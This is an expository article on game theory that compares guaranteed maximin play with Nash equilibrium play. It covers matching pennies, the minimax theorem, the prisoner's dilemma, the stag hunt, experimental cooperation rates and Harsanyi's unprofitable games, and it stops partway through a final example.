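# Guaranteed payoffs versus trust in the other player's rationality: maximin play, Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

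## Guarantees, best replies and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions by several parties when the result for each depends on what all of them do. The parties are called players, a player's complete plan of action is a strategy, and the number that measures how much a player values an outcome is a payoff. Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, lists rival firms, election campaigns and the struggle between genes among the applications of game theory. A player is usually called rational if their choice maximises their expected payoff given what they believe.

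A player who must act without knowing what the other will do can reason cautiously or trustingly. The cautious player chooses the strategy whose worst possible result is best. This guarantees at least that result without any assumption about the other player. The trusting player assumes the opponent is also rational, predicts what they will do, and chooses the strategy with the highest payoff in response. Both approaches lead to the same strategy in some games, but when they lead to different ones, it matters a great deal how sure the player can be that the opponent is rational.

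### Games as tables

A table can fully describe a game between two players with finitely many strategies. One player, Row, picks a row and the other, Column, picks a column, without knowing each other's choice. The cell where the choices meet lists Row's payoff and then Column's. This format, called the matrix form, also covers games with many moves. A strategy is a full set of instructions for every situation that might come up, so even chess amounts in principle to one choice by each side from an enormous list, as Forgó (2004) explains in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*.

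A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. A dominant strategy is a best reply to every strategy the other player has. The standard example is defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, which gives a payoff of 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A player with a dominant strategy does not need to guess what the opponent will do, but most games have no dominant strategy.

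A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Its payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A pure strategy involves no chance.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by switching alone. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined it in terms of "countering". One set of strategies counters another if each strategy in the first gives its player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set that counters itself. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their strategies.

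### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In matching pennies each player lays down a coin. Row wins a penny from Column if the coins match, and loses one if they differ.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. If Row always shows the same side, Column can win every time by showing the opposite one, so without randomising Row can guarantee only −1.

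Now let Row show heads with probability *p* and Column show heads with probability *q*. Row's expected payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). If *p* is one half, the first bracket is zero, so Row is guaranteed an expected payoff of zero whatever the value of *q*. Column can exploit any other mix. If Row shows heads 60 per cent of the time, Column can always show tails, and Row then loses an average of a fifth of a penny per game.

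A player's security level is the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee whatever the other player does, and here Row's is zero. A strategy that guarantees the security level is called a maximin strategy because it maximises the minimum expected payoff. The guarantee applies only to the average, since Row still wins or loses a penny in each round. It holds even if Column learns Row's probabilities, but not if Column sees the coin before choosing.

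None of this depends on the symmetry of the pennies game. Forgó's example is a penalty kick, with invented but plausible numbers of goals per ten attempts. The kicker wants the number high and the keeper wants it low.

| | Keeper: right | Keeper: middle | Keeper: left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kicker: right** | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| **Kicker: middle** | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Kicker: left** | 9 | 8 | 5 |

With pure strategies, the kicker can guarantee only 5 goals, by always shooting to one side, and the keeper can hold the kicker to 8, by always staying in the middle. Mixed strategies close this three-goal gap. If the kicker shoots right and left with probability 5/12 each and down the middle with probability 1/6, the expected score is about 7.17 whichever way the keeper moves. If the keeper mixes with the same probabilities, the expected score is also about 7.17 whatever the kicker does.

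Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the gap always closes. Forgó recounts that the French mathematician Émile Borel had tried to prove this, failed, and come to doubt that it was true. In symbols, write *u*(*p*, *q*) for Row's expected payoff when Row plays the mixed strategy *p* and Column plays *q*. For every finite two-player zero-sum game,

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,u(p,q)\;=\;\min_{q}\,\max_{p}\,u(p,q).$$

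On the left, Row commits to a mix first and Column replies to minimize Row's payoff. On the right, Column commits first and Row replies to maximize that payoff. A player never does worse by going second, so the left side is at most the right. By the theorem, the two sides are equal when players can mix, so going second gives no advantage. This common number is the value of the game. Row can guarantee at least that much, and Column can guarantee that Row gets no more.

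In zero-sum games, playing cautiously and trusting the other player's rationality lead to the same strategies. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives the proof that a pair of strategies in such a game is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are maximin strategies.

Playing for a guarantee can still mean giving up winnings. Suppose Column shows heads three times in four. Row's half-and-half mix earns zero, while always showing heads would earn half a penny a game. As Schmid notes, a strategy with a guarantee may not exploit an opponent's mistakes, even gross ones. Daniel Ellsberg raised this difficulty in 1956 under the name of the "reluctant duelist", asking why a player facing a possibly naive opponent should stick to the equilibrium mix.

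Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, offer a partial answer. They impose two conditions on which actions are plausible for each player. All of a player's plausible actions must be best replies to the same belief about the opponent, and they must stay plausible after the implausible actions are removed from the game. In almost all zero-sum games, the plausible actions are then exactly those used in equilibrium. The conditions don't determine the probabilities with which players choose these actions, however. A player may choose heads more often to exploit a careless opponent, but has no reason to play an action that the equilibrium never uses.

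### The security level in any game

Most games are not zero-sum, and in most of these the other player is not an enemy, but a player can still calculate as if facing one. Row replaces each of Column's payoffs with the negative of Row's payoff in the same cell. The result is a zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem applies, and the value of this new game is Row's security level in the original. Column can do the same with Column's own payoffs. Every player in every finite two-player game therefore has a security level and at least one maximin strategy.

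Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that a player needs to know only their own payoffs to find a maximin strategy. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the strategy efficiently, whereas nobody knew of a comparably fast general method for finding equilibria when they wrote in August 2026.

A player's equilibrium mix, by contrast, depends on the opponent's payoffs, and sometimes only on those. The lecture slides *Computing Nash Equilibrium; Maxmin* contain a two-by-two game in which Row must randomise half-and-half in equilibrium, because only that mix leaves Column indifferent between left and right. Changing one of Row's payoffs for playing "up" from 80 to 320, or to 44, does not change this mix. Yet according to the slides, people who play the game nearly always choose up when that payoff is 320 and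 nearly always choose down when it is 44.

Equilibrium does have one firm connection with the security level: every Nash equilibrium pays each player at least that much. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the equilibrium strategies, *m*₁ a maximin strategy of player 1, and *v*₁ player 1's security level. Then

- *u*₁(*e*₁, *e*₂) ≥ *u*₁(*m*₁, *e*₂), because *e*₁ is a best reply to *e*₂;
- *u*₁(*m*₁, *e*₂) ≥ *v*₁, because *m*₁ pays at least *v*₁ against anything.

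The first inequality holds against *e*₂ but may fail against any other strategy, so the proof covers only what player 1 receives when *both* players follow the equilibrium. It establishes no guarantee for a player who follows *e*₁ while the opponent does something else. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a three-by-three game in which the only equilibrium gives each player 5.75 and the security level is 5.5, but the equilibrium strategy guarantees just 2.5. A player who chooses it over the maximin strategy lowers their guaranteed payoff by 3 points for the chance to gain an extra 0.25.

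They also use this game to point out that a maximin player often receives more than the maximin guarantee. The usual case for equilibrium play compares the equilibrium payoff only with that guarantee. Here, two maximin players earn 6.125 each, which is also more than the equilibrium payoff. Neither is playing a best reply, so each could earn even more by switching alone.

### What equilibrium play relies on

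If a strategy is good only when the other players do their part, a player needs to know when to count on them. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what the players would have to know. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because everyone is making a best reply.

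Aumann and Brandenburger's main result for two players covers the more usual case, where neither player knows the other's action for certain. Each player then has a conjecture, a set of probabilities for the other's actions. In their interpretation, Row's mixed strategy may represent Column's uncertainty about what Row will do, so Row need not randomize. They show that if each player knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

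Call the players Rowena and Colin, and suppose Colin thinks Rowena might play some action *a*. Colin knows Rowena is rational, knows her payoffs and knows her conjecture about him, so *a* must be a best reply to that conjecture. The same holds for every action Rowena thinks Colin might play. Every action with positive probability in one conjecture is therefore a best reply to the other, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

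"Know" here means "assign probability 1 to", and the knowledge has to be mutual, meaning that both players have it. Common knowledge also requires that both know that both know it, and so on without end. For two players, mutual knowledge is enough for equilibrium, although many theorists had assumed that common knowledge was needed. With three or more players, the players must also have started from shared probabilities, and their conjectures must be common knowledge.

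These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. But Aumann and Brandenburger also show that the result no longer holds if any one of the conditions is dropped.

The oddest requirement is that a player know the opponent's conjecture. They illustrate it with a car buyer who knows the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman relies on, and so knows what he expects of her. They rightly don't make too much of this example, because a player rarely knows what an opponent expects. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, proves that mutual knowledge of rationality and mutual knowledge that beliefs will turn out correct can contradict each other in general games. The two are consistent in two-player zero-sum games, which is another way those games are easier.

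### Three doubts about an opponent

Each of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions can fail on its own, and each failure is a different reason to distrust the opponent. A small coordination game, used both by them and by Brandl and Brandt, shows all of these failures.

| | Colin: A | Colin: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both playing A is an equilibrium, and so is both playing B. In a third equilibrium, each plays A with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. Rowena should play A if the probability that Colin plays A is above 1/3, and B if it is below.

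Colin may be irrational, for example if he misreads the table or chooses by habit. Rowena can then infer little about his behaviour from his payoffs, however well she knows them. Such doubt does not always prevent equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a case in this game where Rowena is certain that Colin will play B but thinks there is an even chance that this choice is irrational, given what he expects of her. Colin does play B, and because Rowena is certain he will, she plays B too, which gives an equilibrium.

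Colin may instead be rational but have payoffs that Rowena does not know. Suppose a third party has promised him 3 extra points whenever he plays B. B is then his dominant strategy, so he plays it, and if Rowena trusts the printed table and plays A, she gets nothing. Holzman observes that bridge players can take knowledge of the game for granted once they have learned the rules, but that this assumption is more problematic in real life.

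Colin may also be rational, with payoffs that Rowena knows exactly, and play his part in a different equilibrium. If he expects her to play B and she expects him to play A, they each play what they expect of the other and both get zero, though neither has made an error of reasoning. Such a mismatch does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria give a player the same payoff, as Nash pointed out, and the equilibrium strategies are also maximin strategies. In other games it can reduce payoffs considerably. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe a game with two equilibria, one giving the players 4 and 2 and the other 3 and 5, in which a mismatch gives both zero. If each player picks between the two equilibrium strategies at random, with even odds, both average 1.75, although each could have guaranteed 2 whatever the other did.

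Strategic uncertainty is doubt about what the other player will do even when the rules and payoffs are known. Uncertainty about the payoffs is a separate matter. Colin may be irrational, or he may be playing a different equilibrium. His past play may show whether he reasons well, and talking to him beforehand might settle which equilibrium he has in mind.

Rowena's security level is the same under all three, because calculating it requires no information about Colin. By playing A one time in three, she guarantees herself an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever he does, which is a third of what she would get if both played A.

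## The prisoner's dilemma played once

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the coordination game between Rowena and Colin, a player's best choice does not depend on what they expect the other to do. Each player has one action that pays more whatever the other does, yet when both take it, both do worse than if both had taken the other action.

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood devised the game in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. They wanted a hard test for Nash equilibrium. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) recounts that a single pair of players played the game a hundred times for stakes of a few pennies. Over the hundred rounds, equilibrium play would have earned one player nothing and the other $0.50, while steady cooperation would have earned them $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65, which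 Dresher and Flood took as evidence against equilibrium. Nash disagreed, telling them that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, because each player can react to what the other has done. He expected quite different results if the players changed opponents and learned nothing about the others' choices until the end.

The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates Tucker's handout to May 1950. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. The name "prisoner's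 dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

Game theorists call silence cooperation and confession defection, and replace the sentences with points.

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T (temptation) is 5, R (reward) is 3, P (punishment) is 1 and S (the sucker's payoff) is 0. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. This holds here because 6 is more than 5.

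### The same answer for every belief

Let *q* be the probability Row assigns to Column cooperating. Row's expected payoff is 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, from defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *q*, which is at least 1 for every value of *q* and reaches its maximum of 2 when Row is certain that Column will cooperate.

Defecting is also the maximin strategy. If Row cooperates with probability *p*, the worst case is that Column defects, and Row's expected payoff is then 1 − *p*. This is highest when *p* is zero, so Row's security level is 1, and only defecting with certainty guarantees it. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, since a player who cooperates with any positive probability would gain by cooperating less.

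A cautious player and a player who trusts the other's rationality therefore both defect. The argument depends only on the player's own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so none of the three doubts about Colin affects the choice.

This makes the game a poor test of whether people rely on each other's rationality. Someone who defects may be cautious, may have predicted that the other player would defect, or may have expected cooperation and wanted the 5 points. Cooperation is more informative, but not about this reliance. Someone who cooperates has either misread the game or cares about something other than their own points.

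### Greed, fear and the stag hunt

For any payoffs, the advantage of defecting is

$$q\,(T-R)+(1-q)\,(P-S).$$

The first term is what Row gains by exploiting a cooperator, and the second is what Row saves by not being the only one to cooperate. Experimenters call these two motives greed and fear. With the usual numbers, greed is worth 2 points and fear 1. Because both are positive, the sum is positive whatever Row believes. If one of them changes sign, the sign of the sum depends on Row's belief.

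Suppose T falls from 5 to 2, so that exploiting a cooperator pays less than cooperating with them.

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row: defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players no longer have a reason to defect out of greed, but they still have a reason to defect out of fear. This game is a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can leave to catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, paying each player 3, and mutual defection is still one, paying each player 1. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating pays 3*q* on average and defecting pays 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above one half.

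The maximin strategy is still to defect, because cooperating can pay 0 and defecting never pays less than 1. Two cautious players therefore finish in the worse equilibrium. A player who is 90 per cent sure that the other will cooperate can expect 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.9 from defecting, so defecting gives up 0.8 points on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that maximin makes more sense in zero-sum games, where a rational opponent tries to lower the player's score, whereas the other hunter in a stag hunt may be happy to see the player do well.

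Trusting the other player to be rational isn't enough to decide what to do either, because this game, like Rowena and Colin's, has more than one equilibrium. How confident a player must be that the other will cooperate depends on the payoffs. In the encyclopedia's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone is worth 0. A player should hunt stag only if the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Someone who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats the two actions as equally likely, should take the hare.

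The two games also differ when the players move in turn. If one hunter visibly goes first, the difficulty disappears, because the first hunter can foresee that the second's best reply to a stag hunter is to join in. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player still does better by defecting whatever the first has done, and a first player who foresees this defects too. But the first player no longer has a dominant strategy. If the second player answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation with probability *r*, then cooperating first gives an expected payoff of 3*r* and defecting first gives 1, so cooperating is better when *r* is above one third. The first player therefore has to judge how selfish the second player is, which is never necessary in the simultaneous game.

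### When the other player's payoffs are unknown

Unlike a player in the stag hunt, a player in the prisoner's dilemma can ignore the other's payoffs. Suppose Row has the stag hunt payoffs but Column's T is still 5. Defecting is dominant for Column, so Row should defect as well, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium even though only Column would gain by defecting against a cooperator. Row reaches this conclusion only by knowing Column's payoffs and trusting Column to act on them.

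If Row isn't sure which payoffs Column has, even a generous view of Column may not justify cooperating. Suppose Column's T is 5 with probability *h* and 2 otherwise. Column then cooperates with probability at most 1 − *h*, and Row should cooperate only if Column's probability of cooperating is above one half. If *h* is more than one half, Row should defect, however willing Column would be to cooperate with a T of 2. Defecting can also be Row's better choice at a smaller *h* if Column has similar doubts about Row. Defecting guarantees Row 1 point in all these cases.

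In the single-play prisoner's dilemma, uncertainty about the other player's rationality changes Row's expected payoff but not Row's best choice. Kreps and co-authors showed that it does affect the best choice when the game is repeated.

### Arguments for cooperating anyway

Some philosophers and scientists think that rational players should cooperate even when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they assume that others who reason equally well will reach the same answer to the same problem. Two such players will either both cooperate, for 3 points each, or both defect, for 1 point each, so they should cooperate.

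The argument doesn't require perfect agreement. Suppose the other player's choice matches Row's with probability *m*, whichever action Row takes. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*m*, and defecting has one of 5(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 5 − 4*m*. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *m* is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. Rationality in the ordinary sense does not imply this correlation. Row has to believe that the other player's reasoning is similar enough to Row's own for the two choices to be correlated.

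The standard reply is that Row's choice has no effect on Column's, even if Row's leaning towards cooperation is good evidence that Column will cooperate. Defecting adds 2 points to Row's score if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects. Being sure that Column is superrational, and so will cooperate, only makes defecting more profitable. A superrational player who wrongly expects the opponent to cooperate gets 0, less than the 1 point that defecting guarantees.

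Philosophers have the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more, yet people who take only the closed box tend to leave much richer. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it indicates about the world, so it favours taking one box and cooperating with a near-copy of oneself. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, so it favours taking both boxes and defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each view still has committed defenders.

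The philosopher David Gauthier argued for cooperation in another way, by considering which dispositions benefit the people who have them. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. The argument requires that other people can see this disposition at least some of the time. Gauthier called players whose intentions are completely visible "transparent", and the encyclopedia suggests that real people are at least "translucent".

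To see how well people must read each other, suppose that a share *s* of the population are constrained maximisers and that everybody else always defects. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *a* and earn 3 each. Otherwise they both defect and earn 1. A constrained maximiser mistakes a defector for a fellow cooperator with probability *b*, and then gets 0 while the defector gets 5. On average, constrained maximisers earn more than defectors when

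$$\frac{a}{b}>\frac{1+3s}{2s}.$$

Gauthier's case is weakest when constrained maximisers are rare. If they are half the population, they must recognise each other at least 2.5 times as often as they mistake a defector for one of themselves. If they are a tenth, they must do so more than 6.5 times as often.

Critics accept that the disposition can benefit a player but deny that this makes the cooperative act rational. Once the other player has seen Row's good intentions and decided to cooperate, Row earns 5 by defecting, so the other player has little reason to expect Row to carry out those intentions. The rule is also hard to state coherently. If each player plans to copy the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their plans, and if one plans to copy while the other plans to do the opposite, no pair of moves fits both plans.

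Peter Danielson avoided some of these problems by designing computer programs that could read and run each other's code. One of them, an approximation to Gauthier's rule, cooperated with copies of itself and defected against programs that always defected. Whenever it could reach a decision, it seemed guaranteed to get at least P, as a defector is. But choosing a program that nobody can later change is not the same as choosing between cooperating and defecting. Unlike Danielson's players, the prisoners can't commit themselves or verify each other's commitments.

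### How often people cooperate

Experimenters pay in money, but people may value other things too, including the other player's payoff. Suppose Row values each of Column's points at *w* of Row's own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is still dominant if *w* is below one quarter, but cooperating is dominant if *w* is above two thirds. In between, the best choice depends on what Row expects Column to do. People who cooperate in the laboratory may therefore be choosing rationally in a game that, given what they value, is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

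People often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested how changing the payoffs affects cooperation. They gave the two actions neutral labels and checked that participants understood the payoffs. The payoff for mutual cooperation (R) was always 500, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) was 600 or 800, and the payoff for mutual defection (P) was 200 or 400. A lone cooperator's payoff (S) was 10 or 45 per cent of P, which made eight games in total.

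In one experiment, students at Nottingham and workers recruited online played all eight games, learned the results only at the end, and were paid for one game chosen at random. Students cooperated between 28 and 49 per cent of the time, depending on the game, and online workers between 40 and 60 per cent. In another, 1,609 online workers each played a single game, which is as close as an experiment comes to the one-shot dilemma of theory. Between 47 and 64 per cent cooperated.

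Because the payoffs varied independently, the experiments can separate the motives. The table gives average cooperation rates, in per cent, across the four games on each side of each comparison.

| Comparison | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear:** S is 45% of P, or 10% | 38, or 36 | 50, or 48 | 56, or 55 |
| **Greed:** T is 600, or 800 | 41, or 33 | 54, or 44 | 56, or 55 |
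| **Gain from cooperating:** P is 200, or 400 | 42, or 32 | 52, or 46 | 59, or 52 |

Fear made almost no difference in any group. Greed mattered to people who saw several games side by side but not to those who saw only one. Only the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection had an effect in every group. A player interested only in money would have ignored all three, since defecting is dominant in every game.

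*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) had used data from 96 earlier studies with more than 3,500 participants and reached a different conclusion, that the risk of cooperating alone best explained how cooperation varied in one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 games behind this finding and kept only those that met both conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The estimated effect of risk shrank from −0.255 to −0.045 and was no longer statistically significant. Only 36 games remained, so this reanalysis alone would be weak evidence against fear as an explanation, but the controlled experiments support the same conclusion.

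Participants who expected the other person to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.48. This fits what economists call conditional cooperation, a willingness to cooperate if others do. Someone with that attitude prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, so for them the game is a stag hunt, in which the best choice depends on what they expect the other player to do. The causation could also run the other way, since people may guess what others will do from their own inclinations. Beliefs in the single-game experiment were unreliable because most participants seem to have expected the other person to pick whichever action was labelled "A", whatever the payoffs.

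Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, studied a different game that removes both the temptation to exploit cooperators and any gain from cooperating. A Twitter poll inspired the game. Respondents chose between a red pill, which was always safe, and a blue pill, which was safe only if more than half chose it. Of more than 68,000 respondents, 65 per cent chose blue. In the laboratory version, 98 people played ten rounds in fixed groups of seven. In the basic game, defectors always received £1, while cooperators received £1 if at least four group members cooperated and nothing otherwise. Defecting guarantees the most anyone can earn, so neither caution nor trust gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

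Even so, 68 per cent cooperated in the first round, before anyone had seen the others' choices, and 62 per cent did so over all ten rounds. Optimism can't explain this, because a player certain that everyone else will cooperate still earns no more by cooperating. Random choice can't explain it either, because it would produce cooperation at most half the time.

Concern for the other cooperators is a better explanation. When exactly three others cooperate, a fourth cooperator saves each of them £1. If each of the six others cooperates with probability 0.7, this happens 18.5 per cent of the time, and a cooperator loses their own £1 about 7 per cent of the time. Cooperating therefore has an expected cost of 7p and an expected benefit to the others of about 56p, so anyone who values another person's pound at more than about 13p of their own should cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs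 of 5, 3, 1 and 0 requires much more concern for the other player. The threshold is lowest for someone who is sure that the other will defect, and even then it is 25p.

One result does not fit this account well. Doubling the reward to £2 doubles both the cost and the benefit, so the standard model of such preferences predicts no change in cooperation, but cooperation averaged 44 per cent with the higher reward and 70 per cent in the basic game. Konovalov and colleagues therefore suggest that concern for others grows more slowly than the amount of money at stake. However, only two groups of seven played for the higher reward, and in the first round their cooperation rate was 71 per cent, the same as in the basic game.

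## Games where equilibrium pays no more than the guarantee

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cautious player and a trusting player both defect. In some other games they choose different strategies, yet the trusting player can expect no more than the cautious player is guaranteed, even if the opponent is fully rational. The economist John Harsanyi discussed an example of such a game in 1964.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
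|---|---|---|
| **Row: *x*** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row: *y*** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

No cell of the table is an equilibrium. Row prefers *x* against left and *y* against right, while Column prefers right against *x* and left against *y*, so in every cell one of them would rather switch. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

Let Row play *x* with probability *p* and Column play left with probability *q*. A player randomises in equilibrium only if both actions give the same expected payoff, so each player's mix must make the other indifferent. Column expects *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, from left and 2*p* from right. These are equal when *p* is 4/5, and Column then gets 8/5. Row expects 3*q* from *x* and *q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − *q*, from *y*. These are equal when *q* is 1/2, and Row then gets 3/2.

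To find a maximin mix, each player looks only at their own payoffs. Row earns 1 + 2*p* if Column plays left and 2 − 2*p* if Column plays right. The first rises with *p* and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet, at *p* = 1/4. Row then earns 3/2 whatever Column does. Column earns 2 − *q* if Row plays *x* and 4*q* if Row plays *y*. These meet at *q* = 2/5, where Column earns 8/5 whatever Row does.

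The guaranteed payoffs equal the equilibrium payoffs, but the mixes differ. Row plays *x* with probability 4/5 in equilibrium and 1/4 to secure the guarantee. The table shows the expected payoff of each mix.

| Strategy | Worst case | Against the opponent's equilibrium mix | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row's equilibrium mix** | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| **Row's maximin mix** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Column's equilibrium mix** | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
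| **Column's maximin mix** | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Row's equilibrium mix earns only 0.4 if Column always plays right, 1.1 points below the guarantee. Column risks much less, because its equilibrium mix never falls more than 0.1 below the guarantee.

### Why the two mixes differ

A little algebra turns the expected payoffs into

$$u_1=\tfrac{3}{2}+4\left(p-\tfrac14\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right),\qquad u_2=\tfrac{8}{5}-5\left(p-\tfrac45\right)\left(q-\tfrac25\right).$$

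Row controls only *p*. Row's maximin mix, *p* = 1/4, makes the product in Row's own payoff zero, so Row gets 3/2 for any *q*. Row's equilibrium mix, *p* = 4/5, makes the product in Column's payoff zero, so Column gets 8/5 from either action and has no reason to leave the equilibrium. In matching pennies, the two players' payoffs are the same product with opposite signs, so a half-and-half mix makes both payoffs constant.

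The payoffs of almost any two-by-two game can be put in this form. If the probabilities in the brackets all lie between 0 and 1, the constant at the front is both the player's security level and the player's payoff in a mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi called such a game "unprofitable". Here the term means a game whose equilibrium gives each player only the security level, while the equilibrium strategies do not guarantee it. Matching pennies is not unprofitable in this sense, because its equilibrium strategies do guarantee the security level. The economist Manfred Holler characterised the unprofitable two-by-two games in 1990, and Pruzhansky (2011) did the same for two-player games whose equilibrium uses every action.

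### The case for taking the guarantee

Row's equilibrium payoff of 3/2 depends on Column's cooperation, as Harsanyi stressed in 1964, whereas the maximin mix guarantees 3/2 whatever Column does. In 1966 Harsanyi made it a postulate that players should use maximin strategies in unprofitable games.

Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, reached a similar view with less confidence. They did not know what to recommend in a game of this kind, but thought maximin strategies seemed preferable. Aumann (1985) was firmer in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, where he found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

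The argument holds even if Row trusts Column to be rational. If Column plays the equilibrium mix, every strategy of Row's earns 3/2, including the maximin mix. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that whenever an equilibrium pays a player exactly the security level, all of that player's maximin strategies are best replies to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. So Row loses nothing by playing maximin if Column plays the equilibrium, and is still guaranteed 3/2 if Column does anything else.

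Row's equilibrium mix can also earn more than the guarantee, since its payoff of 0.4 + 2.2*q* is above 3/2 whenever Column plays left more than half the time. But in that case always playing *x* earns even more, and if Column plays left less than half the time, always playing *y* is best. So no belief about Column makes the 4/5 mix better than both pure actions. Its only special merit is that it keeps Column indifferent, and Row gains nothing from that. The maximin mix is never the single best reply to a belief either, but it guarantees 3/2, which a cautious player wants.

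### Two cautious players

The main objection to maximin in this game is that each player can gain by departing from the maximin strategy if the other keeps to it. If Column plays left two times in five, Row earns 1.6 by always playing *y*, a little more than 1.5. If Row plays *x* one time in four, Column earns 3.25 by always playing left, about twice the guaranteed 1.6.

If both depart, the result is *y* and left, which pays Row 1 and Column 4. Row now earns less than the guarantee and would rather play *x*, after which Column would rather play right, and so on in a cycle. A rational player who believed the theory that both players will choose maximin strategies would therefore not follow it. The equilibrium theory avoids this problem because a player who believes it has no reason to depart, although in a mixed equilibrium there is no positive reason to comply either.

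This is a stronger objection to maximin as a prediction than as advice. Row loses nothing when Column departs, because the maximin mix still earns 3/2 if Column always plays left. By staying with the mix, Row gives up a possible gain of 0.1 from *y* but avoids the risk of ending with 1. Column has much more reason to depart, because doing so gains 1.65 points.

An unprofitable game can still have outcomes that pay both players more than the guarantee. If Column always plays left and Row plays each row half the time, Row averages 2 and Column 2.5, so both beat the guarantee. Column has no reason to switch, but Row could raise their average to 3 by always playing *x*, which would leave Column with 1. Row would have to hold back, and Column would have to trust Row to do so. *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* (Eilon, 1973) makes the general point that, in games where maximin and equilibrium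 differ, players may find strategies that pay more than maximin, but they need restraint and cooperation to benefit from them.

### How fragile the guarantee is

A maximin strategy protects against everything the opponent could do, including moves no sensible opponent would make. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, shows how much this matters by adding one action for each player to a game equivalent to Aumann and Maschler's. The same change works on Harsanyi's game. Suppose each player can also opt out and get 0, while a player who doesn't opt out loses, say, 0.01 if the other does.

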